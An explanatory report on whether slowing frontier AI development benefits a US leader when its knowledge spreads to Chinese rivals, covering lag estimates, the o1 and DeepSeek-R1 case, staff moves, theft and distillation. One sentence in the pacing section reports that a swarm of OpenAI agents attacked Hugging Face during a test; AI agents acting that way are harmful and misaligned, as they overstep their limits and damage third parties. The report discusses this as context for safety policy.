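# Whether slower frontier AI progress benefits a leading developer when its knowledge spreads to rivals

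## The question and where leaders and followers stand

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It requires very large numbers of specialised chips and researchers who learn which training methods work through expensive trial and error. Only a few companies do it. The main ones in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and those in China include Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. The leader is the developer or country with the most capable models at a given time, and a follower is one that is behind the leader and can learn from it.

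Learning from a leader costs less than discovering things first. A follower can read the leader's papers, study its products, hire its staff, steal its files, or train a model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). A knowledge spillover is the benefit a follower gets in these ways without paying the full cost of the discovery.

Spillovers make it hard to tell what a leader gains from speed. If rivals soon copy whatever the leader finds, racing ahead means funding discoveries that advance the whole field, and the leader's lead may barely grow. The leader then seems to lose little by slowing down, but doing so also gives followers time to catch up, and they might overtake it. Which effect is larger depends on where the followers' progress comes from, which in practice is a mix of copying and their own research. If followers only copied, they would run out of things to copy when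 the leader slowed, and would slow down too. They would keep going if they did all their own research, and each month the leader gave up would shorten its lead by a month.

### Whose lead, and who slows down

The word "leader" can refer to two contests with very different margins. Among US companies, the margin is thin. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. The leader also varies by subject. Lee compared the previous pair of models in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra had the higher overall score, 166 to Claude Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering, 167 to 164.

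The United States leads China by months, and its lead has been steadier than that of any single company. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States. A slowdown that causes an American company to lose first place may therefore leave the country's lead intact, because a domestic rival takes over.

"Slower" progress could mean that one developer slows down alone. Its American rivals then pass it, the frontier advances almost as fast as before, and Chinese followers still have nearly as much to learn from. The company that slowed suffers most of the harm, which is why "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone," as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it.

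If all the leading US developers slow down together, their ranking can stay the same, but they risk the national lead. Spillovers matter most in this case because Chinese developers learn from the American frontier as a whole, and all of it would advance more slowly.

If everyone slowed down, including China, the American lead could survive, but China would have to agree. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use threats to get a mutual deal. Hal Brands, in the American Enterprise Institute's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), also makes American slowing conditional on reciprocal restraint by China. An argument that holds for one company acting alone can easily fail for two countries acting together, but the public debate often conflates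 the two cases.

Pacing means deliberately running frontier AI research below its maximum speed while developers continue to deploy AI. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would keep selling their current models and take longer to develop the next ones.

### Lag and capability gap

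Lag and capability gap both measure how far a follower is behind the leader. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability level and the follower reaching it. The capability gap is the difference in their measured ability on the same date. If the lag stays the same, faster progress widens the capability gap, just as two cars travelling ten seconds apart are more metres apart when both drive faster.

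Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) allows a worked example with real models. It combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into a single scale. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (July 2026) explains that each benchmark has a difficulty *d*, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope *a*, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. In the usual form of such a statistical model, an AI system with capability *C* should score about 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *d*))) on that benchmark. A fitting procedure then finds the values of *C*, *d* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A system can get an ECI score without having taken every test, and the method relies less on hand-picked weights.

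*The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. In a reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, the commenter StanislavKrym read Kimi K3.1 Pro's score off Epoch's graph as 162 and added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that level on April 23. By these dates, the lag at 162 is six months.

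The capability gap in November is 12 points. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 12 points represent a little over ten months of progress.

The six-month and ten-month figures come from the same scores, but they differ because the American frontier sped up. Between April 23 and November 9 the best score rose roughly 12 points in six and a half months, which is more than 20 points a year and well above the earlier trend. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* separates two questions. The backward-looking question is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the answer is six months. The forward-looking question is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The same analysis put Moonshot's own rate of improvement at 13.8 points a year. At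 that rate the company would reach 174 in early September 2027, about ten months after Fable 5.2 did. If Moonshot speeds up as the American companies have, it will get there sooner. The ten-month figure is therefore a forecast that depends on the disputed question of whether a follower's speed rises and falls with the leader's.

Epoch revises its scores, so they can be compared safely only within one version of the index. Epoch AI's May listing had GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.35, but StanislavKrym says it passed 162. GPT-6 Astra moved from 166 in Lee's comparison to 169 in the November newsletter. Both shifts are about three points upwards, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change of method that may explain them. The 162 and the 174 both seem to belong to the later version, so the 12-point gap between them is sound. Comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro's 162 with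 the older scores would probably make GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI launched on July 9 and Lee lists at 162, look like the first American model at that level. The lag would then appear to be three and a half months, instead of the six months found by using one version throughout.

The numbers are uncertain even within one version. In May, Epoch's uncertainty interval for GPT-5.5 Pro ran from 155.8 to 167.5, nearly as wide as the gap between the two countries.

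### Estimates of the American lead over China

Epoch AI has the longest record. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. For early 2026, Epoch compared closed models with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download. The open-weight models were behind by four months on average, and by eight points. At 14 points a year, eight points would take about seven months, so the time lag and the point gap again don't match. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but this comparison is between release policies and should not be used as a comparison between countries.

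The smallest estimates of the American lead date from July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" within days. Moonshot said K3 was comparable to the best American models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire countered this claim with a joint assessment by the US and British governments, but accepted that K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model.

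K3's measured lag behind American models depended heavily on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* put the lag at 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, and at 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. The ECI estimate used a preliminary score of 155.5, calculated for the analysis. Both ranges come from finding the American models that scored just below and just above K3 and counting back to their release dates. Fitting trend lines through many models, to reduce the effect of chance in release timing, gave longer lags of 2.9 and 6.1 months, respectively.

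The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools. K3 is strong in both areas. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, an American model seven months older. The 35 tests that Moonshot published also favored K3, since 24 of them covered vision or agentic work and none covered serious mathematics.

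It is less clear why Chinese developers are closest in coding. The analysis suggests that followers can aim their training at the relevant tests because these are public and suit reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. Distillation may also contribute. The bunching of scores near the index's maximum of 100, which would make leaders look slow, is a poor explanation. Moonshot and Z.ai still showed faster peak progress than the American companies after the scale was stretched to correct for it.

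A small coding gap still matters. K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, and such code saves time and money in AI research. If the contest is over who automates AI research first, a coding-heavy index may measure the gap better than a broad one. Stefan Bauschard argues more generally in *The Race to What?* (2026) that a country can lead in benchmark performance and trail in robotics or cyber defence, and that the differences that count are those that change what one side can do to the other.

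A similar problem affects the claim that the gap has disappeared. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index found the gap "effectively closed", with American and Chinese models trading first place several times since early 2025 and Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. That margin measures the capability gap on one date, and we can't infer much about the lag from it without knowing how many months a 2.7% improvement takes.

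Estimates from the autumn are larger. Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, told a Harvard forum in October that the United States was about six months ahead, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and added that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Both figures are observers' overall judgements. Late that month, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months", and listed export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on them. Nine months is an upper limit, so the forecast does not contradict Sullivan's estimate of six. Abu Baker cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress,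 a US think tank, to dispute the idea that China is only one to three months behind, and infers that American companies could slow down for a month without endangering the lead.

Most of these figures date a capability from its public release, but developers often have a model well before then. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Governments can lengthen the delay. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. When American companies hold models back, the lag measured from public releases shrinks, although their private lead may not. Chinese companies hold models back too, but the effect is likely to be larger on the American side, according to the July analysis, partly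 because US developers test more thoroughly for safety.

On broad measures, six months is a fair estimate of China's lag behind the United States in late 2026, and China could plausibly take ten months to reach the present American level. The lag is probably shorter in coding.

### How pacing became a practical question in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote, as quoted by Fortune, that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They were particularly worried about automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary published when the letter had 1,224 signatures,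 stresses that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not call for an immediate slowdown. By mid-September the letter had close to 1,400 signatures, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026).

Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan for slowing down. He gave two reasons for it. AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. First, each company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what others did. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones, as far as they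 can verify it. Leicht and Singer point out that the industry had not yet decided whether the limits should apply to capabilities, computing power or the split between research and deployment.

Amodei made two claims about China that are in tension. He said that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". But Bauschard reports him as also saying that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party; if they slow by more, those projects could pull ahead and put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that, to protect the lead, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the machines that make them.

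Chinese officials and researchers focused on that request. The commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Singer attributes Beijing's refusal to current geopolitics and thinks it may soften if Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models.

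In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation. The outline includes risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside the companies. It adds speed limits on AI that improves itself and a general power to pace the frontier, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Amodei still opposes a pause and wants export controls. On the value of a lead, Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field."

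Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety work. The American lead is only six to ten months, so under his rule the rest of the time would have to come from Chinese agreement or a wider lead, which is why he insists on limiting China's access to chips. But the rule treats each month of American slowing as shortening the lead by a month. That is right only if Chinese developers would advance just as fast with fewer new American discoveries to learn from.

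## How knowledge spreads through papers, product releases, staff and theft

How much Chinese developers would lose from a slower American frontier depends on what they learn from it now and how much work that saves them. They still need chips and work of their own to build a competitive model, however the knowledge reaches them.

### Papers and open-weight models

A research paper gives every reader the same idea on the day it appears. Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) recounts how OpenAI, then a small lab, used the transformer to overtake Google. This took years because Google's paper didn't explain how to build a chatbot. OpenAI had to find out how transformers behave at much larger sizes and pay for the chips to do so. It launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google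 declared a "code red". Fortune (2026) reports that Google caught up in late 2025, when its Gemini 3 model outperformed its rivals, but has since fallen behind again.

An open-weight release gives followers a finished model that they can modify at once. DeepSeek built some of its smaller models on Meta's Llama. The follower saves the whole cost of training that model, but the weights don't show how the developer made it. Stanford University (2025) compared 13 companies and called DeepSeek and Meta "quite opaque" despite their open releases. DeepSeek published a paper on its method with the weights of its R1 model, but engineers at the AI company Hugging Face still had to start a project to reconstruct the training (Fortune, 2025).

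Little knowledge about the leading American models spreads through open weights today. Chan (2026) told Congress in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that most top American models are closed and available to customers only through paid services.

### What the release of o1 gave away

Rivals can learn from a product even when its developer keeps the method secret, because the product proves that such a product can be built. The clearest case is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

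OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that OpenAI had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more thinking time per question. On AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12%. The announcement left out the algorithm, the training problems and the way OpenAI scored attempts. OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Rivals could have trained their own models on that reasoning, and Epoch AI points out that a modest amount of such training is enough to turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner.

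DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model out in November, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. An early reaction, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, judged it stronger than OpenAI's preview version in mathematics and weaker outside mathematics and coding. The full R1 followed on January 20, 2025, four months after o1. Moonshot released a reasoning model the same day, as Labenz noted in *Reinforcement Learning Works!*

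*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's December version of o1. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for o1, and 71.5% on graduate-level science questions, against 75.7% for o1. R1 was much weaker at recalling facts, scoring 30% on short factual questions, against 47% for o1.

The method turned out to be fairly simple. DeepSeek started from V3, a general model it had just built, and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer *i* received a reward *r*ᵢ. The algorithm, called GRPO, then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

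*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1 each, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Over 10,400 such steps, AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the model needed no examples of good reasoning at this stage. Some of OpenAI's work may have entered the model earlier, since the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI models. DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately.

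Arbel and Tokson argue that o1's release showed competitors such as DeepSeek that the approach would work at scale, which let them move their effort to "a confirmed target". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after one showed it was possible.

But DeepSeek was unusually well prepared. It had introduced GRPO in earlier work, and Epoch AI concluded that it had developed most of R1's ingredients during 2024. Most of the difficulty lay in building a strong, cheap base model, and DeepSeek had one. The company may already have been working towards a reasoning model, so we can't attribute all of DeepSeek's speed to o1. A less prepared follower would have gained much less from the same announcement.

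The four months are also an imprecise measure of the lag. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real lag longer. But DeepSeek released its preview only two months after the announcement, and Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had a reasoning model working within about two weeks of it.

### How much R1 cost

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and training o1 took about ten times as many, 4 × 10²⁵. The R1 figure is fairly solid because DeepSeek published V3's number of active parameters (37 billion) and training tokens (14.8 trillion), where a token is a word or piece of a word. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for V3. Epoch's early estimate for the reinforcement learning added about 0.6 × 10²⁴.

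That addition now looks too high. Guo and colleagues later disclosed that turning V3 into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours. At the 5 to 20% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for reinforcement learning, that is at most about 10²³ operations. R1's total compute barely changes, because V3 accounts for nearly all of it.

The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little. OpenAI has confirmed neither assumption, so the tenfold ratio could be very wrong. Even if the ratio is right, it doesn't measure what DeepSeek saved by copying, since much of the difference may come from DeepSeek's own efficient design.

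At $2 an hour, the 147,000 hours cost $294,000, on top of about $5.3 million for V3. These sums exclude salaries and experiments, including DeepSeek's trials on a smaller model before it moved to the full-size one.

### Reconstruction from public hints

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an earlier example of followers working from partial information. A small academic team built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. According to Epoch AI, the team knew the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not the specific architecture or the training innovations. DeepMind published those details on July 15, 2021, the day RoseTTAFold came out.

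RoseTTAFold, the academics' copy of AlphaFold 2, was good but clearly worse. It scored about 80% on the main measure of accuracy in a protein-prediction contest, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Epoch roughly estimates that the academics used half as much computing power. The outline helped them achieve most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the details they lacked may account for much of the remaining gap.

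### Staff moves and espionage

Staff who move to a rival bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which approaches failed and which settings keep a large training run stable. The follower that hires them pays their salaries plus the cost of putting that knowledge to use. In June 2026 John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic (Kahn, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported data from the firm Zeki on the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over a year. Anthropic hired a quarter of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%.

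Those moves spread knowledge among American companies. Researchers have less incentive to move to China. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Informal talk also spreads knowledge more easily between companies that are close together, as many of the leading ones are in the San Francisco Bay Area. Staff moves therefore probably erode an individual company's lead more than America's, although none of these figures includes people who leave American labs for Chinese ones.

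Theft could spread more knowledge than any other channel. A thief who copies a model's weights immediately gets the result of the whole training effort and needs only the chips to run it. Stolen code and experiment records would also help with building the next model. Arbel and Tokson consider AI companies softer targets than the facilities that hold nuclear secrets, and think their security is often too weak to stop a capable state. They mention one known theft of proprietary data from a major AI company and warn that other breaches may have gone unnoticed. This is a reason to take theft seriously, but it doesn't show how much of China's progress has come from it. A leader that slowed down could use some of the time to improve its security.

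### Why copying ideas does not close a tenfold compute gap

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI concludes that copied ideas probably can't make up for a gap of that size.

A developer's effective computing power is roughly the number of chips it has multiplied by how efficiently it uses them. If a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower, it keeps that advantage even if the follower copies all its methods and becomes equally efficient. To draw level, the follower would need methods ten times as efficient as the leader's, which it can't get by copying the leader. Some ideas even favour the developer with more chips. The transformer, for instance, brings larger savings in larger training runs.

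Copying also takes time. A follower that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. In that time, the frontier would advance about 3.5 points on Epoch's capability index at the recent trend of 14 points a year.

The follower has to run experiments too, because a hint is rarely enough to show what works in practice. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* uses figures that became available when MiniMax and Z.ai went public. Both companies spent much more on experiments and other development work than on the final runs that produced their models. Epoch takes this as a sign that spillovers have not removed the need for experiments. The spending is weaker evidence of how much money spillovers save, since a company that saves money by copying may spend it on original research.

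R1 looks like a counterexample because it roughly matched o1 with perhaps a tenth of the computing. Epoch argues that reasoning was an exceptional breakthrough, which improved efficiency far more than most new methods do and arrived while every company was still working out how to use it. Epoch doesn't rule out another such breakthrough.

Its argument is also about catching up with the leader, which is harder than staying a steady distance behind. A developer with a tenth of the compute could stay within several months of the leader for years by copying its work.

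### What leaders learn from followers

Ideas also travel from China to the United States, and Chinese developers make this easy by publishing model weights and detailed technical reports. Chan testified that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in these papers. Stanford HAI (2026) counts 41 Chinese papers among the 100 most cited in AI in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1 appeared, according to Arbel and Tokson. Many American companies also build products on Chinese models. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which saves Airbnb money but doesn't show that frontier developers are learning from Alibaba.

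It is harder to tell how much OpenAI or Anthropic has taken from Chinese research, because neither publishes its training methods. They have little reason to ignore free technical reports from capable rivals, and Epoch notes that the big labs still follow the academic literature. They can also apply whatever they adopt with far more chips than Chinese labs have, which is another reason copying narrows the gap less than the o1 story suggests.

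### Why chipmaking and stealth aircraft leaked slowly

Some technologies stay with their inventors for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits on advanced chips. They argue that the lead in both depends on industrial capacity, enormous investment and tacit manufacturing knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down.

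Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography shows that knowing a technology is possible can be of little help in reproducing it. Chinese chipmakers have known for years that EUV machines work, and China has had ambitious plans for its chip industry since 2014. Yet Chan says that Chinese factories still have to make advanced chips with an older type of machine, exposing the same layer several times, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but commercial use is probably years away. Part of the delay comes from export controls, which stop Chinese companies from buying EUV machines and many related tools.

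DeepSeek could test the idea behind o1 in software on chips it already had. The main reinforcement learning run took 512 of them a little over eight days. A failed attempt would have taken DeepSeek about a week, whereas a chipmaker has to get many physical processes right before it learns whether they work together.

Arbel and Tokson conclude from this that the American lead rested largely on compute until o1 shifted the competition to algorithms, where Chinese labs could innovate. Epoch still considers compute the most important factor. R1 supports Arbel and Tokson on how quickly a new method spreads, but Chinese developers still need chips to use it, and chipmaking is the industry where catching up is slowest. The United States could therefore lose its lead in methods much more easily than its lead in chips.

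### Leading developers now disclose less

American developers have become more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*.

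Disclosure about individual models has fallen too. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer reveal the training code, size, amount of data or training time of several of their largest systems. Analytics Drift reports that Stanford's transparency index for AI companies fell from 58 to 40 in a year, and that developers released 80 of the 95 most notable models of 2025 without training code. The index also covers topics such as energy use, so its fall overstates the loss of technical information useful to rivals.

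Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's stricter rules may have made it less attractive to people who want to publish. DeepMind has been losing staff to its competitors, and its embargo may have contributed to this, spreading some of the ideas it was meant to protect.

Knowledge could also leak through outside safety testing. Stan (2026) reported in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators may publish because they worry about trade secrets. Amodei's pacing plan would give evaluators access like that of employees, so this concern is likely to grow.

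Developers may next cut back on product releases. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at both companies doubt whether their most powerful models can ever go on sale. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, adds that they are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, rivals would have no product to study and might not learn for some time that a new method had worked, though they could still find out through departing staff or theft.

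## Distillation: training a model on a rival's outputs

While a model is on sale, rivals can also use it to train their own through distillation. They send it questions, keep the answers and train a weaker model to imitate them. Distillation passes on what a model can do without revealing how its developer built it, and it works only while the follower can query the leader's model.

### Teacher, student and training data

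The stronger model is the teacher and the weaker one is the student. The student's developer collects a large set of prompts, such as coding tasks or mathematics problems, and sends them to the teacher. It discards bad answers, such as those that fail an automatic check, then trains the student to predict the rest word by word. After enough examples, the student handles new prompts of the same kind much as the teacher would.

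Developers routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models (Toner, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Academics also distil commercial models, and companies mostly accept this. American developers object when a competitor, without permission, distils their models to build a rival product, which their terms of service forbid. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes this "adversarial" use from authorised distillation.

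Google researchers introduced the original technique in 2015, for image and speech recognition. It transfers more information than text answers do. Before a language model writes each word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. The original technique trains the student to match all of these probabilities by minimising

*L* = −Σ *p*ₜ(*w*) log *p*ₛ(*w*)

where *p*ₜ(*w*) and *p*ₛ(*w*) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to word *w*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "flu" 60%, "cold" 30% and "measles" 10%. The student learns all three numbers from a single example. If the student's developer has only the text, the student learns that the teacher wrote "flu", and the formula shrinks to −log *p*ₛ(flu). It would need many answers to the same prompt to learn that "cold" was half as likely.

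A rival usually has only the model's text outputs to train on. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the paid services for closed models don't give customers the information the original technique needs. Most people now call both methods "distillation".

Even the text a rival receives is incomplete. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning since o1, and Google first showed Gemini's reasoning and then hid it, probably for fear of distillation. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, considers final answers without the steps that led to them very hard to train on, which makes reasoning the most valuable thing a rival can extract.

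Followers can also use a teacher to write practice tasks for the student or to grade the student's work. In all these cases the leader's chips produce the training data and the follower pays only for what it uses, so distillation is partly a way of renting the leader's compute. Interconnects argues that this suits Chinese developers that have money but can't buy enough chips.

### How much computing distillation saves

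The clearest numbers come from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. By Epoch AI's count, this took about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on AIME, on MATH (a broader and easier set of competition problems) and on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

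| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The largest student model scored 97% as high as R1 on MATH and 87% as high on GPQA. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge amount of general text. Epoch estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for scores like these several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH.

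Small students lose much more. The smallest kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. It scored 34% on GPQA, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. The loss is less visible on MATH because that test is easy for all these models. Epoch would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad abilities.

The gains can also be narrow. That smallest student solved more than twice as many AIME problems as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which solved 12% and is surely the better model for most other purposes. A follower that distils for particular tests can look close to the leader on those tests and still be well behind on other tasks.

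There is less evidence on broader abilities. Olmo 3, a fully open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens, which took about a sixth of the computing. Epoch treats this sixfold reduction as an upper bound on the effect of distillation, because distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training. OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones, also suggest a severalfold reduction. Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts.

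Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold but does not close it. If distillation made a follower's compute four times as effective, for instance, a tenfold disadvantage would fall to 2.5-fold. Even Olmo 3's full sixfold saving would leave the leader with 1.7 times as much effective compute as the follower. Both calculations overstate the follower's gain, because developers spend most of their research compute on experiments, and distillation replaces only some of those.

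### Why followers still need their own reinforcement learning

Distillation helps most at the start of post-training, the stage that turns a general model into a capable assistant or agent. Lambert describes how a developer moving into a new field would collect prompts, get answers from a frontier model and use them to teach its own model the basics. He gives the example of CritPt, a set of hard physics problems on which American developers are far ahead. After this initial training, the developer still has to generate and filter more data and train the model extensively with reinforcement learning.

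The teacher can't supply the attempts that reinforcement learning rewards. These have to come from the student, because the aim is to correct the student's own mistakes. Interconnects notes that producing these attempts takes up most of the computing at this stage. The follower has to pay for that computing itself, and it also needs simulated workplaces where the model can practise and automatic graders to score its work.

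Chinese developers also use reinforcement learning. Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2.5 on coding, vision, reasoning and agentic tasks, and Z.ai put GLM-5 through three successive rounds of it, according to training summaries published by Interconnects. Lambert expects distillation to keep losing importance as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

The newest frontier model may not be the best teacher. Lambert reports that open projects have had great difficulty using the strongest models as teachers and that a smaller one often works better. Some teachers make the student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. If this holds for Chinese developers too, they need the latest American model less than one might expect. But MiniMax seems to have thought the latest model was worth using. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*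 (2026) reports that when Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

A distilled model can occasionally outperform the model it was trained on. Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert thinks much of Sonnet's strength came from distilling Opus well. A Chinese developer could in principle surpass an American model this way, but it would have to add a lot of good training of its own, and the American developer would meanwhile be working on a successor.

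### The campaigns against Claude

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running campaigns to extract Claude's abilities, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

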